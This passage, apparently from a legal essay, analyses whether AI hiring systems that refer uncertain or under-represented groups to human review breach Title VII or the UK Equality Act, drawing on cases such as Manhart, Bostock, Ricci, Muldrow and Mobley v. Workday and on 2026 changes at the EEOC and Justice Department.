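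The employer would say, correctly, that the model is less accurate for group B, and that this is why it refers the group to human review. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made its female employees pay almost 15% more into the pension fund. The Court accepted that women live longer on average but held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man. In the hiring example, the model would make the correct decision for 75 of the 100 applicants in group B, but the employer sends all 100 to human review because of the model's errors on the other 25.

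The employer might reply that the pension department made a prediction about women, while its own rule is based on a prediction about software. This may make the rule less insulting, but it still sends each applicant to a different process because of her group.

Good intentions don't help an employer either. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could prove they were infertile. The company said it wanted to protect unborn children, but the Court held that a policy that explicitly classifies people by sex is disparate treatment even without malice. The same reasoning applies to an employer that sends group B to human review to spare them the model's errors.

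The test for causation comes from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. A court imagines changing only the person's protected trait. If the outcome would change, the trait is a but-for cause, even if there were other causes. Group membership meets this test for Anna and Beth, the two applicants with identical files, because it alone determines which of them goes to the recruiter.

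Beth may not need to prove this much. Under section 703(m), an employer is liable if the trait was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice. But if the employer shows it would have made the same decision anyway, Beth can't get damages or the job.

A system that learns when to defer is a harder case. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, discusses a thought experiment by the law professor Charles Sullivan, in which an employer tells a computer simply to pick good employees and the computer starts choosing by race or sex because these correlate with success. Disparate treatment requires intent or motive, and it isn't clear that anyone in this example has either. Similarly, if a developer includes race among the inputs, a system that learns to defer may learn that membership in group B predicts the model's errors and defer most of the group's cases.

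Bent thinks the intent is clear once a person instructs the system to take race into account, and an employer that writes a group-based rule has done that. An employer that supplied race as an input and let the system learn the rule would have a better argument that it lacked intent. That argument would weaken if the employer noticed that the system was sending one group to review more often and kept using it.

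### Does a referral harm anyone?

To win a disparate treatment claim, a plaintiff must show harm as well as a difference in treatment. Until recently, many courts required that harm to be significant, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said that the department had transferred her out of its Intelligence Division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay, but Bradley's *No More Adjectives… Just Some Harm* (2024) notes that she lost the use of a vehicle and had to work a less regular schedule. The Court held that she had to show only "some harm respecting an identifiable term or condition of employment".

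OnLabor's *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* places this standard between the two that lower courts had used. Most had required something like a serious change in the job, while the D.C. Circuit had held that a transfer based on a protected trait was enough by itself. Justice Kavanaugh would have adopted the D.C. Circuit's view, but he added that the difference would rarely matter because almost anyone in Muldrow's position could show some loss of time, convenience or career prospects.

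Beth can argue that a three-week wait is a loss of this kind, especially if the employer fills jobs in the meantime. She can also rely on section 703(a)(2), which Congress amended in 1972 to include applicants. A rule that puts her file in a separate pile classifies her in the ordinary sense of the word. If people in that pile wait while others take the jobs, the rule at least tends to deprive them of opportunities.

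The employer can answer that *Muldrow* was about someone who already had a job. An applicant has no schedule or company car to lose, and if the recruiter hires Beth, the employer has not refused to hire her. The employer could also make all its offers on the same day, so that the review delays nobody. And it can point out that the recruiter is right about 80% of group B and the model about 75%, so the review improves Beth's odds of a correct decision.

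Harm from inconsistency is harder to prove than harm from delay. If two recruiters would reach different decisions about Beth, her result depends partly on luck, which could help or hurt her. She would have trouble showing that she had lost anything unless the recruiter rejected her.

The case is different when someone is rejected. In the simplest version of the rule, the model decides about everyone in group A and the recruiter decides about everyone in group B. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group B are suitable, everyone accepted gets a job, and the recruiter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model and the recruiter would disagree about 35 people.

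| | Suitable (60) | Unsuitable (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Model would accept, recruiter rejects | 9 | 8 |
| Model would reject, recruiter accepts | 12 | 6 |

Group B as a whole does slightly better with the recruiter, getting 56 acceptances instead of 55. But 17 of its members, nine of them suitable, would have got the job if they had belonged to group A. After *Manhart*, the employer can't answer them by pointing to the 18 others who gained. These 17 have the strongest claims, because failing to hire someone is the first thing section 703(a)(1) forbids.

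They could also prove their claims unusually easily. Bent explains that a rejected candidate who gets access to an employer's algorithm and data during a lawsuit can rerun the program without the race-aware instruction and compare the results. Here, the 17 would run their files through the model as if they belonged to group A. Getting that far is hard because applicants rarely know how an employer reached its decision and usually can't demand its data until a court has let the case proceed.

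Beth's case is weakest if the review takes no extra time and ends in an offer. She may then have no claim, even though the employer sorted her by race. If she loses time, money or the job because of the review, she probably has a claim.

### Can the group left to the machine sue?

Anna could bring a claim too. Some courts used to demand extra evidence from members of a majority group, but the Supreme Court ended this in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, who is heterosexual, said her employer gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Court ruled unanimously that the same standard of evidence applies to all disparate treatment plaintiffs, whether they belong to a majority or a minority.

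Anna would complain that a recruiter would have read her file if she had belonged to group B. If the model rejected her and the recruiter might have accepted her, she has lost a chance at the job. This is harder to prove than Beth's claim, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's decision. Anna would have to persuade a court that a recruiter who never saw her file would have accepted her, perhaps by showing that the recruiter accepted people from group B with similar records. If she proves only that race was a motivating factor, the employer may still limit what she can recover by showing that the recruiter would also have rejected her.

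The employer can't defend a referral rule by showing that it harms both groups. In *Bostock*, the Court said that an employer who fires a woman for being too masculine and a man for being too feminine doubles its exposure under Title VII rather than avoiding it. A referral rule can likewise harm some people in both groups, and each of them can sue.

### Different cut-offs on employment tests

An employer might replace the blanket rule with a separate abstention threshold for each group. This raises a problem under section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991. The section forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores for" them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

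Congress was reacting to a practice called race-norming. By the late 1980s, many public and private employers used an aptitude test from the Department of Labor, which converted each raw score into a percentile within the test-taker's racial group. In Bent's example, a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate in the 45th percentile and a Black candidate in the 83rd. State employment services then used the percentiles to decide whom to refer for jobs.

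Suppose the employer automatically accepts applicants from group A at a score of 0.8 or more but requires 0.95 from group B, because the model is overconfident about that group. An applicant from group B with a score of 0.9 goes to the recruiter, while one from group A with the same score gets the job. This looks very much like using different cut-off scores for the two groups. The employer could reply that group B applicants below 0.95 get a second look instead of a rejection, but the cut-off still decides who gets a job without one.

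The closest ruling is *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), in which a federal appeals court considered how a Louisiana city hired firefighters. The city separated candidates' civil service exam scores by race and sex, and the court held that this amounted to using different cut-offs and violated section 703(l). According to Bent, the court also reasoned that a valid affirmative action plan would not have made the practice lawful, because the plan would still have to comply with the specific ban. Separating the scores affected which candidates moved forward, whereas an abstention threshold affects who decides about them. A court could treat that difference as important, but *Dean* gives the employer little reason to expect it.

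Bent's opening example suggests that a blanket rule has the same problem, even though it gives group B no score. He imagines a city whose written exam predicts success well for white firefighters but badly for others, while a field exercise does the reverse. The city wants to give the written exam a weight of 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else. Bent says this would violate Title VII despite the city's good reason for it. Refusing to score one group is an extreme version of the same idea, with the score given a weight of 100% for group A and zero for group B.

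All of this assumes that the model is an "employment related test". Bent argues that a machine-learning model is not one, because Congress used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII and was worried about written ability tests in 1991. He thinks an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could interview white applicants with a high school average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because a grade average is not a test. He cites no ruling about an algorithm.

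His argument is more convincing for some hiring software than for others. A program that reads résumés resembles the grade average, since both are based on what applicants have already done. A video interview in which every candidate answers the same questions and gets a score for adaptability looks a lot like a test. An employer that used HireVue's scores with a different cut-off for each national origin would be taking a serious risk.

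Courts have allowed different physical fitness standards for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a case about an FBI requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, a federal appeals court accepted such standards in principle because the sexes differ physiologically and the two standards could be equally demanding. An employer might argue by analogy that two thresholds are equally demanding if they produce the same error rate. But when a hiring model performs worse on women, the cause is usually its data, not physiology, and the analogy would not help an employer defend different thresholds by race.

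### Possible defenses

An employer accused of disparate impact can defend a practice by showing that the business needs it. Section 703(k)(2) bars this defense for intentional discrimination, so the employer can't justify a group-based rule by proving that it improves hiring.

Section 703(e) contains an exception for jobs in which a person's religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that it is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The exception does not cover race or color. It would rarely justify sending one sex to human review either, because the Court held in *Johnson Controls* that the qualification has to concern a worker's ability to do the job, and a model's inability to score women is unrelated to how well women work.

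*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) offers a more promising defense. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. Of the 19 firefighters who became eligible for immediate promotion, 17 were white and two were Hispanic. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit from minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. The city could have justified it only with "a strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable.

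The employer would first need evidence that the model rejects too many people from group B. Low accuracy alone doesn't show this, because a model can be 75% accurate for group B and still accept its members as often as anyone else. If the group is small, the evidence is also likely to be weak. For example, if the model accepts 360 of 900 applicants from group A (40%) and 7 of 25 from group B (28%), the gap is only about 1.2 standard deviations. The Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a sign of discrimination.

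The city also lost in *Ricci* because it could have defended itself against the lawsuit it feared by showing that the exam was related to the job. Bent expects most employers to be in the same position, since a model that has learned to predict good performance is arguably job-related almost by definition. But if the model predicts badly for a poorly represented group, the employer will struggle to defend using it on that group, so its fear of liability is more reasonable. Even then, the employer could remove the risk without sorting anybody by race, by fixing the model or no longer using it, and a court would probably want to know why it had not.

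The remaining defense is voluntary affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court allowed a company and a union to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of the plant's skilled jobs roughly matched their share of the local labor force. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a county agency to count a woman's sex in her favor when deciding on a promotion. The agency's short-term goal was to put women in 3 of 55 expected openings.

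Bent sets out the conditions these cases impose. There must be a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job. The plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests or completely block their advancement. If it sets aside a specific number of places, it must be temporary.

An employer that refused for decades to hire from group B might meet the first condition. But a group can be scarce in the dataset and well represented in the employer's own workforce, for example if a vendor trained the model on other companies' workers.

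It is also strange to call a rule affirmative action when it may leave people waiting. The defense makes sense as an answer to Anna's claim that the employer gave group B something better, but it makes very little sense as an answer to Beth's claim that the employer gave her something worse.

When the employer decides to use human review also matters. Bent reports that one federal appeals court distinguished setting up a fairer procedure in advance, which can count as affirmative action, from throwing out the results of an existing procedure because of their racial makeup, which falls under *Ricci*. An employer that decides before applications arrive to have a recruiter read group B's files is in a better position than one that scores everyone with the model and then withdraws group B's scores because it dislikes the results.

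### What the EEOC changed in 2026

In 1979, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, published guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans. For decades, an employer that followed them in good faith had an additional defense if it was sued.

The agency voted to withdraw the guidelines on June 29, 2026, effective July 6. The EEOC (2026) said they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions, because they were written to help minorities and women while the statute protects every individual equally. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains that employers cannot rely on the guidelines for decisions made after the withdrawal, though the defense may survive for earlier decisions.

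The withdrawal did not change Title VII or overrule *Weber* and *Johnson*. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the EEOC declined to say whether the two cases are still good law and left the question to the Justice Department. Federal contractors also still have separate duties to recruit people with disabilities and protected veterans.

Losing the guidelines may matter little in practice. DirectEmployers notes that the EEOC could not find any court decision in which they had protected an employer. The guidelines also applied to written plans based on an employer's analysis of its own workforce or practices, and few employers would have written one just to decide which applicants a model should score. But the EEOC, which investigates complaints, has made clear that it is suspicious of race-conscious programs even when they are meant to help, so an employer with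 a group-based rule can expect less sympathy from it than before.

The withdrawal also weakens part of Bent's argument. He wanted courts to allow race-aware corrections even where a job had no history of segregation, if testing showed that the uncorrected model would probably produce a large racial disparity. He drew support from the EEOC guidelines, which had allowed employers to act on the likely effects of practices they were considering.

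### Is every use of race discrimination?

Legal scholars disagree about where this analysis should start. Bent begins with *Ricci*. If a developer designs a model to take race into account, even for a good purpose, he expects a court to find disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang similarly argued in 2020 that courts are likely to regard most methods for making algorithms fair as forms of affirmative action. All three hope to defend at least some of these methods as affirmative action.

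Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disagrees with their starting point. The law does not forbid every decision made with race in mind. Employers may, for example, collect data on applicants' race or try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Kim argues that many ways of removing bias from a model are also lawful, including fixing gaps in the data and reconsidering what the model should predict. These methods need no special justification because they don't discriminate against anyone.

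She argues in part that there is no correct model from which a fairer one departs. Developers make many choices, and models that perform equally well can disagree about particular people. A white applicant who would have been hired under an earlier version had no right to that version. Her argument is a good answer to Bent's idea of rerunning the program without its fairness instruction, since the second run shows only what one of many possible models would have done.

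That argument is a much weaker defense of group-based abstention, because the employer has already chosen its model and Beth can compare her treatment with how the same model would have handled her file if she had belonged to group A. Kim treats the use of race at the moment of prediction as a distinct problem. She thinks some uses are probably unlawful and others fall in a gray area, and she sees strong arguments for allowing some of the gray-area uses.

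Bent and Kim have also disagreed about what an employer may do with a biased model. In earlier work, Kim argued that an employer may stop using one, because no applicant has a right to be judged by a particular model. Bent agrees, but says that discarding a model is very different from repairing it with instructions that refer to race. Group-based abstention falls between the two, because the employer discards the model for some applicants and keeps it for the rest. Since the employer makes that choice based on each applicant's race, abstention is closer to the repairs that Bent thinks need justifying.

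It therefore matters a great deal whether a method uses group labels only in training or also at decision time. Group DRO and the sufficiency penalty use them only in training, so the finished system treats Anna and Beth, whose files are identical, the same way. Group-specific thresholds need the labels at decision time. On Kim's account, using the labels only in training may well not be discrimination at all. Bent would probably still ask for a justification, but he accepts that the stage at which race enters the process could matter to a court.

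Even using group labels only in training may not stay legally safe. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) consider an employer that finds a racial gap in its screening model's results and retrains the model on reweighted data to narrow it. They warn that a court following *Ricci* could treat the retraining as racial discrimination, although no applicant's race affects how the finished model treats her. They worry because the Supreme Court increasingly reads the Constitution as requiring colorblindness and distrusts any use of race, whether to help or to exclude. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case from April 2026, the Court narrowed the circumstances in which a state may draw election districts with race in mind. Five weeks later, a majority of the Court referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution".

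Banks and colleagues describe where the law may be heading, though they disagree with that direction. They acknowledge that *Callais* did not change Title VII. *Ricci* may also apply more narrowly than it seems to, since many of the New Haven firefighters had studied for months before the city threw out their exam results. Applicants have made no comparable investment in how a developer weights old records. The warning is more pressing for public employers, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds them directly and courts apply their strictest test to any racial classification.

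Employers can also face legal trouble for doing nothing. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, point out that the same federal office questioned Microsoft's plan to double its number of Black managers and, in 2020, announced a $3 million settlement with the company over hiring disparities that affected Asian applicants. They call this the hiring paradox and propose ranking candidates only as far as the evidence allows.

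Suppose Adam, a white man, scores 90 on an evaluation, Tia, a Latina, scores 85, and John, another white man, scores 83. If the evaluation is biased against Latinas by an unknown amount, the scores support ranking Adam above John, but they don't show whether Adam or Tia is better. Salem and colleagues would leave that comparison open. They connect this to banding, the practice of treating scores too close to distinguish as equal. In this kind of abstention, the employer withholds a comparison between two people and doesn't single out either of them for review.

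In 2001, in a case about Chicago's firefighters, a federal appeals court held that banding is not in itself race-norming, because it only removes meaningless differences in score. The court added that banding would be race-norming if an employer adopted it to make one group's lower scores look higher.

That condition limits what Salem and colleagues' approach can do for a poorly represented group. If the employer gives Tia a wider margin of uncertainty because she is Latina, it is using her ethnicity to interpret her score, and section 703(l) may apply. Salem and colleagues are dissatisfied with models that assign the same bias to everyone in a group and prefer to estimate the uncertainty in each person's evaluation. An employer could base Tia's margin on features of her own file, such as a garbled transcript or a university missing from its records, and apply the same method to Adam. It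 would then have a much stronger defense against a disparate treatment claim, even if Latina applicants ended up with wider margins on average.

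## Is a neutral uncertainty threshold lawful if it sends more of one group to review?

An employer that sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a recruiter applies the same rule to everyone, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail. But in the hiring example, the employer refers 40% of group B and only 10% of group A under this rule. If the law protects group B, its members could claim disparate impact, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Their success would depend partly on whether being referred is a disadvantage.

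### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It then required new employees in any other department to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests, requirements that Black applicants were much less likely to meet. The company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

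Congress wrote the test into section 703(k) of Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with less impact.

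### Is a referral a disadvantage?

The best-known measure of impact is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

In the hiring example, 90% of group A and 60% of group B get an automatic decision. The ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, which fails the test. The gap is also about 8.5 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

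But the rule compares how often people get something they want, such as an offer or a promotion, and many automatic decisions are rejections. If human review is the better process, group A is disadvantaged, because only 10% of its members get a review, compared with 40% of group B's. That ratio is 0.25, which looks even worse. The calculation can't show which process is better, so someone has to establish that first.

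Final hiring rates would help show whether the threshold disadvantages the group sent to review more often. Suppose 40% of the automatic decisions in each group are job offers, and the recruiter hires the same share of referred applicants from both groups. If that share is below 40%, the group with more referrals will have a lower overall hiring rate. The share may be that low if the employer has filled most of the jobs by the time the recruiter reads the referred applicants' files.

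| Share of referred applicants hired | Group A hired | Group B hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 1.00 |
| 20% | 342 (38%) | 32 (32%) | 0.84 |
| 10% | 333 (37%) | 28 (28%) | 0.76 |
| 0% | 324 (36%) | 24 (24%) | 0.67 |

If referred applicants do as well as everyone else, the uneven referrals have no effect on who gets hired. Even if their chances are halved, the result passes the four-fifths test. The ratio falls to 0.67 only if the recruiter hires none of the referred applicants, which is also the only row where the gap exceeds two standard deviations.

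*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) gives some support to an applicant who challenges the referral without showing a gap in hiring. Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written exam at 68% of the rate for white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed it. Unlike the exam, however, a referral doesn't eliminate anyone. Carla, one of the 40 members of group B whom the threshold refers, would have to persuade a court that a three-week wait tends to deprive her of job opportunities, even if the group as a whole gets its share of jobs.

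Beth has a different problem, because her 93% confidence score means the model decides her case without human review. These automatic decisions are wrong far more often for group B than for group A, but the usual statistics in disparate impact cases compare selection rates, not error rates. If the model accepts too many unsuitable people from group B and rejects too many suitable ones, the two kinds of error can cancel out in the selection rate, so the four-fifths test detects nothing.

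Small numbers can also make a disparity hard to prove. If only five people from group B had applied and the model had abstained on two of them, the referral rate would still be 40%. But even if group B's underlying rate were 10%, the same as group A's, the model would abstain on at least two of five applicants about 8% of the time by chance. A group that is scarce in the training data is often scarce among applicants too, so the people most likely to face abstention may be the least able to prove a pattern.

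### Can the employer justify the threshold?

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, wrote that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She was thinking of software that scores people, and the test is awkward to apply to an uncertainty threshold, which measures the model's confidence and not the applicant's ability. The employer would have to argue that the threshold is job-related because it helps the whole process pick suitable people.

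That argument works for the applicants as a whole, but almost all of the errors the reviews prevent are in group A. If the recruiter is wrong about 20% of the cases she reviews, the threshold delays 40 members of group B to prevent two errors. Section 703(k) doesn't specify whether the employer has to justify a practice separately for the group that bears the impact.

Carla may do better at the third step. The employer could hold all its offers until the recruiter has finished, which would remove most of the disadvantage and keep the reviews. Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments with decision trees suggest that equally accurate models can be uncertain about different people, so the employer might also find a model that sends the two groups to review at more similar rates. After *Ricci*, choosing a model for its effect on racial groups carries a legal risk that holding the offers doesn't.

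### The federal government's retreat

The federal government now opposes most disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, Bloomberg Law reported that the EEOC would close workers' disparate impact charges, according to a letter to the agency's chair from Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee.

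On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines made employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. The opinion limits liability to practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (as quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News).

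The opinion would make each step harder for an applicant. She would have to show that the practice itself, rather than some outside factor, caused the gap. Courts would presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer could defend one by showing that it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Any alternative she proposed would have to be equally effective. An uncertainty threshold would almost certainly be lawful under this version of the law, because it has an obvious purpose and a shortage of data is an innocent explanation for its uneven effects.

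On July 1, former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal, summarized in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because it has always forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the guidelines push employers to hire by race. They also object to its use of *Callais*, a case about deliberately drawing voting districts by race. They warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking that they predict anything relevant to the job.

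The former officials have the better argument about the statute. Section 703(k) requires the employer to prove that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that it is. But the statute's text can't resolve a constitutional objection, and nobody can be sure how the current Supreme Court would rule on one.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, that would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC appears not to have issued the rule by early December. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, had already removed the guidelines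 from its own hiring regulations. In October, the EEOC also withdrew its advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

Withdrawing the guidelines would not change the statute. The EEOC says that its power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, records and reporting. Courts have long treated the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, so they could keep using it or rely on tests of statistical significance. Employers would lose the guidelines' explanation of how to show that a test is valid.

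### Private suits and the Workday case

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts, and a later administration could reverse it. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. For example, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups.

The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. The rejections often came outside business hours, and one arrived less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, the court let disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it allowed a nationwide collective action to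 go forward and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy".

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reported that the suit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge found this argument odd for a company based in California, since it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every other state.

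None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates, and the case is about rejections, not abstentions. But if a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, it could be liable for an uncertainty threshold it sets. And if a recommendation system used by many employers counts as a single policy, a threshold a vendor sets for all its customers probably does too.

### Do algorithms make these claims easier to prove?

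Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law works better on algorithms than on people. They disagree with most scholars in the field, including Pauline Kim, who wrote *Race-Aware Algorithms* and in 2017 called the law "a poor fit" for algorithmic hiring decisions.

Kim and Eisler argue that because an algorithm is consistent, a gap between groups is easier to measure in its decisions than in the shifting judgments of many managers. They add that language models can answer the same question differently each time, but their overall pattern is stable enough to test. They cite a study that had such models assess about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

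An algorithm is also a single practice that an expert can run again with different inputs. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to let a potential 1.5 million women sue as a group because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion. With an algorithm, the expert can remove a feature or retrain the model and measure how much the gap shrinks, which makes it much easier to propose an alternative at the third step.

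Finally, they call algorithms "flat", meaning that one fixed process produces the result, without the mixture of mood, workplace culture and bias that shapes a manager's choice. At the first step, the applicant therefore only has to compare the model's outputs for different groups, so it doesn't matter that nobody can see inside it. At the second step, secrecy and complexity hurt the employer, which will struggle to prove that it needs a model it can't explain.

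Kim and Eisler may underestimate the second step. If Bent is right that most hiring models will count as job-related, an employer may not need to explain each feature as long as it can show that the predictions are accurate.

Their argument also applies only to the automated part of a system that defers. An expert could rerun the threshold on past applicants and count the referrals from each group. But once a case reaches a recruiter, the decision is as hard to study as any manager's. Abstention therefore sends a larger share of group B's decisions to human review, where discrimination is hardest to prove. Section 703(k) lets an applicant challenge a whole process as one practice only if its parts can't be separated for analysis. If the employer logs its referrals, the parts can be separated, so the applicant would have to challenge each one individually.

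Kim and Eisler think the constitutional case for using evidence of a gap between groups is strongest when the gap has no explanation other than discrimination, because the evidence then helps expose hidden discrimination. But an uneven referral rate can be explained by the developer having few records from group B, so Carla's statistics may be very clean and still be no evidence of anyone's intent.

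Few such claims have succeeded, even if they are easier to prove. Kim and Eisler attribute this to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they can't see how it treated others. A rejection sent at midnight hints at software, but Carla's three-week wait gives her no such clue because a slow employer could also take that long.

They propose letting testers send fictitious applications to hiring systems, giving regulators the right to audit aggregate results, and requiring employers to report outcomes by group. They model the reporting requirement on the EEO-1 form, on which companies with at least 100 employees report their workers' race and sex each year. But *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose abolishing the EEO-1 requirement.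 The form also covers a company's employees, not the applicants its software referred, so employers would have to report those applicants separately.

### The UK's Equality Act

Sargeant and colleagues believe theirs is the first detailed analysis of uncertainty-based abstention under UK law. Their examples are lending and predicting reoffending, but the Equality Act 2010 defines direct and indirect discrimination the same way for job applicants.

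The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination but, with narrow exceptions, can't justify direct discrimination, even if its motives are good. UK courts have generally treated a neutral criterion as direct discrimination only if it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to being female. Uncertainty matches group membership much less closely. In the hiring example, 60% of group B avoids review, and 90 of the 130 people in the review queue belong to group A.

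Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that some algorithms discriminate directly. On their view, a proxy doesn't have to match a protected characteristic perfectly, as long as the algorithm makes the characteristic a but-for cause of the outcome. Sargeant and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it applies to an uncertainty threshold. Uncertainty is a property of the model, not of the applicant, and is connected to the applicant's group only through the quality and amount of data.

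That answer is less convincing when the trigger is distance from the training data, because the trigger then depends on the applicant's own features. A rule to abstain on any video containing sign language would be very close to a rule about deafness.

Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. Carla would first identify the threshold as a "provision, criterion or practice", then show that it puts people who share her protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The Act has no four-fifths rule. The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v. Home Office* (2017) that claimants don't have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group, which helps an applicant who can show that the model's predictions are uncertain for people like her but doesn't know why.

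Sargeant and colleagues think a slower, less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage by itself. If they are right, Carla could pass this stage without showing that her group lost any jobs, which would put her in a stronger position than in the US. But an employer could reply that its recruiter is more accurate for group B than the model is, and a court might then ask whether the review is a disadvantage.

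The employer can also argue that the threshold is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions is clearly a legitimate aim. The threshold must advance that aim, so the employer needs evidence that reviewers make fewer errors than the model on the cases they receive. Sargeant and colleagues are skeptical, partly because Angelova and colleagues found that most of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm. The threshold must also be reasonably necessary, so the employer has to consider less discriminatory alternatives and explain why they would be inadequate.

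They suggest three alternatives: correcting the model's calibration, setting separate thresholds for each group, and showing reviewers the uncertain prediction with a warning. They say none of these sends people to a separate process, but that is clearly true only of the warning. In the hiring example, accurate confidence scores would send all of group B to review. Separate thresholds would still send people to review, and if they depended on a protected characteristic, they could be direct discrimination, which the employer could not justify.

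Sargeant and colleagues argue that the case against an employer is stronger if the uneven referrals come from a modelling mistake it could have corrected than if the outcomes are truly hard to predict. An employer that has never measured calibration within groups can't show which is the cause.

Public bodies have to check for possible discrimination before anyone complains. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that it was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court said this did not relieve the police of their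 duty.

Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should ask about calibration within groups before it buys a system. For a poorly represented group, there may be too few cases to tell whether the system is calibrated. If a public body asked, learned this and then did nothing, it would be hard to argue that it had given due regard. Private employers and lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

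### Where the law itself asks for a human

Discrimination law treats a referral to a person as a possible disadvantage. Data protection law usually treats it as a safeguard.

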